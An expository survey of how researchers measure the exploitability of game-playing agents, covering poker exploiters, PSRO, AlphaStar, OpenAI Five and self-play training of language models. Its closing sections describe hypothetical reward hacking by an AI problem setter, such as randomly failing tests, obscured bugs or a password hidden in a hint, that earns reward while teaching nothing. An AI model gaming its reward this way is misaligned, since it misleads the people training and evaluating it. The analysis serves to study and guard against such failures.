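Trying many exploiters is still a good idea, as long as researchers pick the best one on one set of games and score it on another. Rudolph and colleagues applied the same principle by retraining with their best settings and new seeds. Timbers and colleagues generally averaged the exploiter's results over its last five network updates, which also avoids picking a result that was high by chance.

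Weak training is harder to remedy, because nobody can prove that an exploiter has found every weakness in a policy. Plotting the exploiter's gain against its training budget helps. If the gain is still rising when training stops, the final figure is too low. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the exploiter may be stuck.

The training curve also shows how hard a policy is to exploit. In Leduc poker, a policy from seven rounds of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01, almost the same as the value of 1 for a player who always folds. But the training curves in Timbers and colleagues' experiment showed that the CFR+ policy was harder to exploit. That difference matters a good deal when a real adversary has limited time.

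### Solly, a Liar's Poker agent

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker, and tested it with a learned exploiter. In this game, each player holds a private hand of digits and bids on how many times a digit appears across all hands. The others can raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone challenges, the bidder may bid once more before the digits are counted. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each opponent one unit if it was wrong.

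Most of the tests used hands of three digits, each from 1 to 3. Solly was trained with R-NaD, adapted from two players to three. R-NaD has strong convergence guarantees with two players but none with three.

The exploiter was a deep Q-network with three hidden layers of 64 units, which learns to predict the value of each action. In the three-player game, it trained for a million steps against two frozen copies of Solly. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat and repeated this for versions of Solly from different points in its training. Every 5,000 steps the exploiter played 1,000 test rounds, and the published score is the average of the last ten tests. Because the score is an average and not the best test result, the second error should be small here.

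Against a version of Solly from 10,000 steps into training, the exploiter earned about 1.0 unit per round. Against later versions it earned about 0.25, with no material difference between the seats. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. Three copies of Solly playing each other would earn zero on average, so the exploiter's gain of 0.25 reflects a real weakness in Solly. Each of the two copies facing the exploiter loses about 0.125 units per round.

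The fall from 1.0 to 0.25 could mean that Solly became much harder to exploit, or that its remaining mistakes became too subtle for a small exploiter trained for a million steps. Dewey and colleagues partly tested the second explanation by training an exploiter with hidden layers four times the size and bigger training batches. It did no better, so network size was probably not the limit. But an exploiter might have found more with longer training, a different algorithm or a better starting point, which made most of the difference in Go.

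Several further tests could separate the two explanations:

- Train the exploiters of the late versions for ten or a hundred times as long and plot the gain. If it stays at 0.25, a stronger Solly becomes the more plausible explanation.
- Start each exploiter from one that already beats an earlier version of Solly, following the curriculum used in Go.
- Give a late version of Solly a deliberate flaw of known cost, such as never challenging a certain rare bid, and see whether the exploiter finds it. If it misses flaws worth 0.2 units, a score of 0.25 says little about what else it may have missed.
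- Use a search-based exploiter such as ISMCTS-BR, which would not share all the weaknesses of a deep Q-network.

None of these would cover two opponents working together against Solly. The exploiter trained alone against two copies of Solly, and in a three-player game two coordinated opponents might do much more damage.

The two-player version avoids that difficulty. Solly played it against two OpenAI language models from 2025, experienced players from 1980s and 1990s Wall Street, and a trained exploiter.

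| Opponent | Hands | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | +19 | 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | +9 | 3 |
| Experienced human players | 100 | −4 | 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −12 | 3 |

The humans played only 100 hands, so their result is consistent with both a tie and an edge as large as the exploiter's. The exploiter's gain of 0.12 per hand is four standard errors above zero, so this version of Solly is exploitable too.

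There is an exact answer to how much of Solly's exploitability that 0.12 represents. The two-player game has only 27 possible hands for each player and 18 possible bids. The option to bid again after a challenge makes the game larger than these numbers suggest, but a calculation like that of Rudolph and colleagues looks feasible, at least for a version with two digits per hand. If the exploiter found nearly all of the exact exploitability in that small game for both early and late versions of Solly, the fall to 0.25 in the three-player game would be much better evidence that Solly had improved.

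## StarCraft II and Dota 2: exploiters inside training and human opponents outside it

Exploiters can help train a policy as well as test it. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league where some agents were trained only to beat the others. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its program for the team game Dota 2, by ordinary self-play at about the same time. Both games are far too large to compute an exact best response, so the evidence on exploitability comes from other trained agents and human players.

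### An unbeaten pool can still be exploitable

League training is related to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general scheme that Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017. PSRO plays every pairing of policies in its pool and records the average results in a payoff matrix. It treats the matrix as a small game and computes a mixture, which assigns each policy a probability. It then trains a new policy to beat the frozen mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats.

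The mixture determines the method. Using an equilibrium of the small game as the mixture gives the double oracle algorithm, and using equal weights gives fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy means training only against the latest opponent, which can cycle without making progress.

An equilibrium of the pool is safe against every policy in the pool, but not against policies outside it. Suppose the pool for rock-paper-scissors starts with the flawed policy from the first section, which plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2.

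| Policies in the pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best gain by a pool member | Best gain by any opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed policy | Flawed policy | 0 | 0.3 |
| Flawed policy, always-paper | Always-paper | 0 | 1 |
| Flawed policy, always-paper, always-scissors | 2/3, 2/15 and 1/5 of each | 0 | 0 |

Always-paper is the best response to the flawed policy, so PSRO adds it. It beats the flawed policy and becomes the equilibrium of the new pool. But it loses every game to always-scissors, so exploitability rises from 0.3 to 1, even though no policy in the pool can beat it. One more round solves the game. In a large game, training usually ends long before the game is solved, and McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-Play PSRO* that exploitability can rise by any amount along the way.

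A variant called Anytime PSRO chooses the mixture that loses least to the best opponent from outside the pool, and trains that opponent at the same time. With the two policies in the table's middle row, it would play the flawed policy two thirds of the time and always-paper one third, and no opponent gains more than 0.2 against that mixture. Exploitability cannot rise from one round to the next, because the method can keep the previous mixture by giving the new policy no weight. But this guarantee holds only up to approximation error, and a learned opponent may miss weaknesses.

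Self-Play PSRO also adds a randomised policy in each round. This policy trains against the opponent's best response, and the algorithm adds the policy's average over the round to the pool. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool of deterministic policies needs all three moves before any mixture is safe, but one good randomised policy would be enough. McAleer and colleagues found that Self-Play PSRO worked better than both earlier versions in Leduc poker.

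### How AlphaStar's league chose its opponents

In StarCraft II, two players build armies and see only part of the map. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents, four for each race, which all started from networks trained to imitate human games. The league regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as extra opponents, and had almost 900 of these copies after 44 days.

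| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, plus earlier versions of them if it wins less than 20% | After every saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | A 25% chance after every saved copy |

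Main exploiters search for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters search for strategies that no agent in the league can counter. The league saves a copy of an exploiter once it beats its targets in more than 70 per cent of games, or when it reaches a time limit. Main agents then train against the saved copy. An exploiter only has to expose a weakness, so it need not play well overall.

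Main agents meet past players more often if they lose to them. If $w_B$ is the learning agent's win rate against player $B$, it faces $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1-w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-w_C)^p},$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Take $p = 2$ and three past players that the agent beats in 95, 50 and 20 per cent of games. It would play them in about 0.3, 28 and 72 per cent of these games. Main exploiters that are struggling use the weight $w_B(1-w_B)$ instead, which favours opponents near their own level. For the same three players, the shares would be 10, 55 and 35 per cent.

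Weighting all opponents equally would waste many games on players the agent already beats. It would also do little to train the agent to stop a rare strategy, because one bad match-up among hundreds hardly affects the average. Vinyals and colleagues describe their weighting as an approximation to improving the worst result, which is closer to reducing exploitability than improving the average would be.

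The finished league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter and about 200 involving only main agents, counting only cycles where each player beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. The difference is partly because nine of the twelve learning agents were exploiters, but also because later main agents consistently beat earlier ones.

### What the exploiters added

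Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map with only Protoss players to measure the effect of each type of agent. Elo is a rating of playing strength. Relative population performance is the expected result when two leagues play each other, each using its best mixture of agents.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
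| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Vinyals and colleagues treat relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but it is based only on opponents from the other league, so a high score does not rule out weaknesses.

They also compared ways of choosing opponents when the league contained only main agents.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
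|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted towards hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current agent only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current agent, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

(The win rates are averages of the lowest value over the course of training.)

Plain self-play earned an Elo rating almost as high as the combined method's, but its agents typically lost more often than they won against at least one of their own earlier versions. The combined method's agents won 71 per cent of their games against the earlier version they did worst against. Each rating comes from 11,000 games but does not account for variation between training runs.

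### Which test opponents were held out

Exploiters inside the league are training opponents, much like the random player after opponent mixing in Territory Paint Wars. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. The exploiters may instead have run out of time, because each one restarted from the imitation network after every saved copy and faced main agents that kept improving. Solly's falling exploiter scores in Liar's Poker have the same two possible explanations.

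For a held-out test, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents without exploiters. Each followed a strategy chosen by hand, such as an early attack with cannons or an early switch to flying units. During training, the main agents beat a growing share of these strategies, winning more than half of 160 games against each. This is good evidence that the main agents had not over-specialised to the league, although none of the 17 had trained to beat AlphaStar.

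The Elo ratings of the smaller leagues were measured against a less independent set of opponents: the 17 validation agents and 40 early Protoss agents from the full league, half of which were league exploiters. The smaller leagues were separate training runs, so their agents probably did not train against these opponents. Still, about 70 per cent of the test set came from the same kind of league as the one with the highest score. The final rise from 1,693 to 1,824 is hard to interpret because practice against league exploiters may have helped most against other league exploiters.

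A more direct test would be to freeze the final AlphaStar and train a new exploiter against it for much longer.

### AlphaStar against human players

AlphaStar also played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final version won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its ratings were higher than those of 99.8 per cent of ranked players. The service matches players with similar ratings, so 29 losses in 90 games are normal for a strong player and don't by themselves show a particular weakness.

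The people AlphaStar met had not played against it in training, so they count as held-out opponents. Their strategies were less new to it, because it had first learned from 971,000 recorded human games and later training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Human data greatly increased playing strength in the smaller experiments, where an agent trained without it reached an Elo of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used it fully.

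Anonymity also made it hard for players to prepare. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to measure strength under steady conditions, so they stopped testing a midway version early when its identity leaked. They state that the results do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It had fewer restrictions than later versions on what it could see and how fast it could act, and TLO was not playing his usual race. MaNa then won a follow-up game against a prototype with a restricted camera view. He may have learned from his five losses, but the program had also changed, and one game is not enough to tell which explains his win.

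### OpenAI Five's four days of public matches

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five without exploiters (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The system played its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and older versions in the rest. On 13 April 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0.

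A few days later, anyone could challenge it in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) presented this as a test of how exploitable the program was, and acknowledged that its earlier one-against-one bot could be beaten with clever strategies. An exhibition the year before had also given reason for doubt, because a strong human team won the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad characters for the program (OpenAI, 2018).

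In Arena, OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4 per cent, against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Excluding those games lowers the win rate to 99.0 per cent.

The 42 losses were not evenly spread. They went to 29 teams, one of which won ten games. The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. (Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits three other teams with three wins in a row, which is more than these totals allow.)

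WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had turned off learning for the event, so every team faced the same policy and could repeat whatever had worked. It also describes a team that won ten games in a row. A team with an even chance in each game would do this about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had probably found a repeatable way to win. The streak does not give a bound on exploitability without the number of games the team lost.

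Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more positive in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. He said players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but nobody had found an exploit as easy to use as those in hand-written bots. His claim fits the results, since so few teams won more than once, but it does not rule out an exploit that takes skill or practice.

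A later OpenAI experiment gives a far higher lower bound on exploitability than the public matches do. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth of the computing used to train OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and gain is the average score minus 0.5, Rerun's gain was at least 0.48, whereas the human teams' was about −0.494. Rerun had not trained to exploit OpenAI Five and may simply have been a stronger player, so its success doesn't reveal a particular blind spot. But it shows that a 99.4 per cent win rate against the public is weak evidence of how OpenAI Five would do in the worst case.

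### Why an opponent who returns can find more

The average team in Arena played only 2.3 games. Suppose that an attack beats a program 80 per cent of the time, that new teams find it by chance in one game out of 200, and that they lose all the games in which they don't use it. The program would then win 99.6 per cent of its games against new teams. Playing thousands more new teams would only make that estimate more precise.

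A team that played 200 games would have a 63 per cent chance of trying the attack at least once. If it recognised what had worked, it could then win 80 per cent of its games, a gain of 0.3. The program's policy is the same in both cases, but the returning team has had time to look for a best response.

Arena was a better test than isolated games because players shared what they learned. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came in game 459, after more than six hours. This might suggest that players were learning, but the evidence is weak because the program would have had about a 7 per cent chance of winning the first 458 games even if its chance of losing each game had stayed constant.

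A learned exploiter can play far more practice games than any human team, but the resources required limit how often researchers train one. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, try to reduce the resources PSRO needs. Standard PSRO trains a separate best response for each player in every round. Their method records one set of games between the current mixtures and computes every player's response from it.

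However, the recorded games may not include the situations in which the most damaging strategy would work. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce this problem by adding exploratory moves during collection or by periodically returning to separate training. In Leduc poker, the combination came close to standard PSRO's accuracy with far fewer training games. They also report that PSRO methods were more robust than ordinary multi-agent learning, whereas Rudolph and colleagues found policy-gradient self-play well ahead of PSRO in their five games. The choice of games and the amount of tuning may explain the disagreement.

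Anyone searching recorded games for weaknesses in AlphaStar would face the same problem. Its league produced about 130 million games, but a strategy that no league player tried would not appear in any of them. To find such a strategy, an exploiter would have to play new games against the frozen agent and explore moves that the league's players had neglected.

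## Language models trained by self-play in games and problem-setting

A language model can play a board or card game if a program describes the position in words and reads a move from the reply. Several research groups now train language models by self-play in such games. Many of them aim to improve general reasoning more than play, so much of their evidence comes from mathematics and logic problems instead of matches. Other groups have a model set problems for itself to solve instead of playing a game, which makes the idea of a best response much less useful.

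### One model in both seats

SPIRAL, a 2025 method, trains a model on three text games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a three-card deck and bet once. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 29 families of games, 26 of which a language model wrote.

On each turn, the model reads what its player can see, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. A game engine applies the move, and the same model then replies for the other player. At the end, the engine gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw. The training update treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other player's moves as part of the environment. It can't simply maximise the average result of both seats, because that is always zero. The update follows

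$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(R_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\tau_i$ is one player's record of a game, $R_i$ is that player's result, and $b_i$ is the result one would expect from that seat. If the player did better than expected, the update makes the text it wrote more likely.

If the first player in a game averages +0.3, subtracting each seat's average makes a win count as 0.7 from the first seat and 1.3 from the second. This correction doesn't change the update on average, but it removes much of the noise from having the better or worse seat. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and seat. GameSmith has 336 variants of its games, and most come up only a few times in a run, so its method, CRAB, combines two estimates. One is the average result of the same game from the same seat in the current batch. The other is a prediction from the variant's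 rules, size and seat, fitted to the results of earlier batches across all the games.

### SCO-PAL: a higher average, much the same worst case

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) tested its models mainly by having them play games. Its method, SCO-PAL, had the small open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct play itself 1,000 times in each of six games: Breakthrough, Connect Four, Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Nim. For every move in every position, the researchers calculated how often the player who made it went on to win. They fine-tuned the model to imitate moves with a high win rate, then trained it further to prefer those moves to the rest.

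They tested the trained model against four fixed opponents: a random player, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (the April 2024 version), and a tree-search program that simulates up to 1,000 continuations per move. The players alternated seats over 100 games per match-up. For comparison, they trained two other models on self-play games. One imitates every move from a won game, and the other, SPAG, assigns credit to moves using a hand-set formula.

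| Opponent | Untrained | Imitation | SPAG | SCO-PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 42.6% | 40.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 53.5% | 50.5% | 64.8% |
| Random player | 52.4% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 70.2% |
| Tree search | 5.8% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| Average | 32.2% | 43.5% | 41.7% | 50.1% |

(Win rates over the six games, with draws counted as half a win.)

The improvement against GPT-4, which played no part in the training games, is large. But against tree search, the most damaging opponent on the panel, the three trained models are within 0.6 points of each other, so SCO-PAL's lead disappears. In Connect Four and Nim, the search program beat both the untrained model and the SCO-PAL model in every game, so its gain was 0.5, the highest possible when a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. These results show, without a trained exploiter, that the policy is about as exploitable as possible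 in those two games and that training didn't measurably change this.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same four opponents to help choose their method. They compared training against the model itself, a random player and search programs of six strengths, and concluded that self-play was the most effective because it gave the highest average win rate against these four opponents. They compared reward formulas and training stages in the same way. None of the final model's training data came from games against the test opponents, but choosing the method by its results against them somewhat inflates its final score.

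Zhang and colleagues reasonably attribute the success of self-play to the balanced supply of good and bad moves that a model produces when it wins about half its games. The untrained model won only 5.4 per cent of its games against the strongest search program, so it had few good moves to learn from. This resembles the Go exploiter that learned little until its training opponent became weaker. A second round of training, against the original model, improved the results further, but a third made them slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

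The trained models also played each other. SCO-PAL won 54.7 per cent of its games against the imitation model and 52.7 per cent against SPAG. If each pair played each of the six games 100 times, the standard error is about two points, so the second result is consistent with a tie. There is no cycle among the four models. The match-ups used only one model per training method, so they don't show how much the results would vary between separate SCO-PAL runs. SCO-PAL's 77.0 per cent against the untrained model is not a held-out result, because the training data came from that model's games.

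### Gains on mathematics problems

GameSmith's main results are scores on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of moving objects. In the first stage of training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained by self-play.

| Model | Before training | After imitating the larger model | After its own self-play |
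|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points the first model gained. Each of the four models gains between 0.3 and 2.8 points from its own self-play. With SPIRAL's three games and its method of calculating the expected result, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.6 after imitation and 62.5 after self-play.

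One of Li and colleagues' controls shows that a benchmark score may have little to do with play. They trained the same model on the larger model's moves but removed the written reasoning, and its average benchmark score fell to 28.8, well below its starting score. The benefit of the full records must therefore depend heavily on the reasoning text. Training on problems from outside games, again with the larger model's reasoning, raised the average to 60.8, close to the 62.5 from games.

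By contrast, SCO-PAL's average win rate rose from 32 to 50 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (70.54 to 70.65). A gain on mathematics problems is evidence of transfer, but it does not measure how much an opponent could win from the model in the game it trained on.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer to three games outside the training set, always against a random player. The win rate fell from 71 to 67 per cent in Blind Auction, and rose from 88 to 92 in the dice game Pig and from 37 to 60 in Prisoner's Dilemma. If each figure comes from 100 games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. That gain may reflect a simple habit of always betraying the other player, since a player who does this can't finish behind.

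| Evidence | SCO-PAL | GameSmith |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with fixed outside opponents | Four opponents in six games | Also reports win rates on game variants kept out of training |
| Cross-play between trained models | Two models trained by other methods; no separate runs of SCO-PAL | None in the main results |
| Transfer to other tasks | Three new games and MMLU | 13 benchmarks |
| Trained exploiters | None | None in the main results |

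Later papers also use transfer scores to compare other methods with SPIRAL, and these scores do not measure how exploitable SPIRAL is. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 47.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks for SPIRAL with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 42.6 for the untrained model.

This gap could be at least partly filled with little effort, because some of the training games are tiny. Kuhn poker has only 12 situations in which a player must decide. A researcher could ask the model for 100 replies in each, estimate its action probabilities, and work out the best response exactly. The result would be in chips, whereas SCO-PAL reports the percentage of hands won in Kuhn poker, which was 45 per cent against three of the opponents and 35 per cent against the random player. The difference matters because a good poker player may lose many small pots and win fewer, larger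 ones.

### Matching pennies: an opponent fitted to half of the replies

When a best response is calculated from a sample of replies, some of its apparent gain is luck. This selection error affects any exploiter chosen for its measured gain. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how to avoid it with language models. He tested six models as released and did not train them by self-play on his game, so the results illustrate a way of measuring exploitability but don't show how self-play affects it.

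The game is a version of matching pennies in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell gives Row's prize, then Column's, as multiples of a base prize.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set $k$ to 2, 4 or 8. Raising $k$ makes Top look more attractive to Row, but Row's equilibrium strategy stays the same because Column's prizes haven't changed. Column is still indifferent between Left and Right only if Row plays Top half of the time. Column's equilibrium strategy does change. If Column plays Left with probability $q$, Top earns Row $qk + (1-q)$ and Bottom earns $q + 2(1-q)$. These are equal when $q = 1/k$, so at $k = 8$ Column should play Left one time in eight.

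Without a source of random numbers, the models were easy to predict. When they could reason before answering, all six chose Top as Row in at least 95 per cent of replies at $k = 8$. In many replies, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for one action anyway. At $k = 2$, Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the pooled results show Gemma 4 choosing Top 50 per cent of the time, which matches the equilibrium. An opponent who knew the order would win 2 every time, a third more than the equilibrium average of 1.5.

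To measure what an opponent could gain, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves. He used one half to choose the opponent's better action, then calculated what that action earned against the other half.

The split matters a lot with small samples. If a model chooses Top and Bottom with equal probability and an opponent in Column's seat sees ten replies, the more common action will make up about 62 per cent of them on average. An opponent who responded to that action and was scored on the same ten replies would appear to earn 1.62 instead of 1.5, a gain of 8 per cent against a player with no weakness. If the opponent were scored on new replies, the gain would average zero.

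Foster repeated the test after giving the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The models decided whether to use it and how.

| Model | Gain without randomiser | Gain with randomiser | Bounds for an all-knowing opponent, with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 0 to 9.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 6.3 to 16.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 8.7 to 18.8% |
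| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 0 to 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0 to 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 0 to 15.5% |

(Gains are relative to the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.)

With the randomiser, the gains against Haiku and Luna are indistinguishable from zero. But the opponent learned from only five replies per prompt for these two models and Gemini, compared with 20 for the others. With so few replies, it will sometimes choose the wrong action, so the estimate tends to be too low. To allow for this, the last column gives confidence bounds on the gain of an opponent who knows exactly how likely the model is to choose each action. For Haiku, the bounds run from zero to 14.3 per cent.

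Some conditions are also much more exploitable than the averages. At $k = 8$, Nemotron with the randomiser played Left as Column in 30.6 per cent of replies, instead of the equilibrium 12.5 per cent. An opponent who always chose Top would average 0.306 × 8 + 0.694 = 3.14, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium. That is a gain of 68 per cent, compared with the model's average of 13.7 per cent.

The models could use the tool properly. In a separate task that specified which probabilities to follow, the tool cut their average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 per cent of its decisions at $k = 2$ but in only 7 per cent at higher values of $k$, where one action looked better.

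Only the version with $k = 2$ has a constant total payoff. In the others, the opponent's gain doesn't equal the model's loss, so the percentages aren't strictly exploitability. Foster designed this analysis after reading the replies. With two actions to choose from, finding a best response takes no search, whereas an opponent in Connect Four would have to learn a whole strategy.

### When one role sets the problems

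R-Zero (2025) starts with one language model and trains two copies of it. The Challenger writes questions, mostly mathematical, and the Solver answers them. No answer key exists, so the Solver answers each question several times and the most common answer becomes the label. As Li, He and colleagues describe the method, the Solver earns 1 for each answer that matches the label. If $s$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

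$$\min(s,\,1-s)$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. It therefore does best with questions on which the Solver's answers are evenly divided.

If 90 per cent of the answers agree, the Solver averages 0.9 and the Challenger earns 0.1 before the penalty. At 60 per cent, they get 0.6 and 0.4. As long as at least half the answers agree, any gain for one role is an equal loss for the other. Below half, both rewards fall as agreement falls, so if the largest group is only 20 per cent of the answers, both roles get 0.2.

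*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses real programs instead of invented questions. One model plays both setter and solver. The setter breaks a working program and removes the tests that would reveal the fault. The solver sees the removed tests and has to repair the program. It earns +1 for a complete repair and −1 otherwise. The setter's reward depends on the share of the solver's attempts, usually eight, that succeed.

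| Successful repairs | Setter's reward | Solver's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 0.025 |
| 4 in 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

(The setter gets −1 if the bug fails a series of automatic checks.)

The setter's and solver's rewards nearly cancel out if at least one attempt succeeds, but both lose heavily if none does. The setter that harms the solver most sets impossible problems, which every solver fails. This worst case can't separate a strong solver from a weak one, so exploitability is a poor measure of skill here.

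### A setter that earns its reward and teaches nothing

Even a setter that pursues its own reward may be a bad teacher. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough setter could reach its highest expected reward while the solver learns nothing useful. Suppose that each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$. The setter's expected reward works out as

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8,$$

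where the last term is the cost of the risk that all eight fail. This peaks at about 0.37 when $p$ is roughly a quarter. (Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2.) So the setter wants a problem that the solver fixes about one time in four, and the reward doesn't depend on why the other attempts fail.

The setter's most direct trick is to write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. If the rules forbid random tests, the setter can make the result depend on an arbitrary property of the submitted code, which looks random to the solver. If the setter can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program and make the code so obscure that the solver can't find it. In each case, the solver can't improve its results, so the setter earns its 0.37 indefinitely.

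A setter with fewer options could still confine itself to one narrow kind of problem and adjust the difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of multiplying increasingly long numbers. The setter could also chain several problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right 60 per cent of the time, it completes a chain of three 22 per cent of the time. If it improves to 80 per cent, the setter can move to chains of six, which the solver completes 26 per cent of the time. The setter never has to cover other kinds of problem, even though the solver has improved only a little at one kind. Scores in both roles could hold steady throughout training, much like the 50 per cent win rate of a policy that plays its own copy.

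This argument is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their setter found any of these tricks. Their experiments suggest that training, which lasted only 150 steps, gave the setter little incentive to find them. When they replaced the setter's reward with one that ignored the solver's results and only required a valid bug, the solver did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the setter little information about what makes a bug hard.

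A simpler failure did occur when the instructions merely asked for a bug. The setter tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Instructions to remove whole sections of code, or to undo past changes to the program, produced better training material. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the setter close to such instructions and to real code, and stopping training well before it can perfect a strategy of its own. The usual advice for Go or poker is the opposite, because longer training should bring a policy closer to optimal play.

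*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the setter differently. The setter writes a small interactive environment as a program, together with a hint, and its reward is the difference between the solver's results with and without the hint. A test that passes at random would give the setter no reward on average, because no hint could help. But the setter might be able to exploit this reward too, by demanding a secret password and putting it in the hint. That would produce the largest possible difference and teach the solver nothing. Liu and colleagues check each environment and take steps against such reward hacking. They do not report this exploit, but it remains a possibility to test for.

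### Replacing the setter, the solver or the judge

A solver's success rate on its own setter's problems is a poor measure of progress, because the setter adjusts the difficulty. A better test uses problems from someone else. Benchmarks of real software faults replace both the setter and the judge on a large scale, since human programmers made the mistakes and wrote the tests that determine whether a repair works.

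Wei and colleagues' model gained 10.4 percentage points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the 731 public problems of SWE-Bench Pro. Both sets describe faults in ordinary language, and the solver had never seen such descriptions in self-play. The model also did better throughout training than one trained on human-written problems for the same programs. The standard error for a comparison on SWE-bench Verified is typically about two points, so the 10.4-point gain is much larger than the test's noise, but the standard error doesn't account for differences between training runs.

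One solver trained only on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse on the two benchmarks combined than the solver whose setter kept changing. This result supports training the setter and solver together. It doesn't show how either solver would do on bugs from a setter not used in its training, because the comparison changed only the training problems, not the test.

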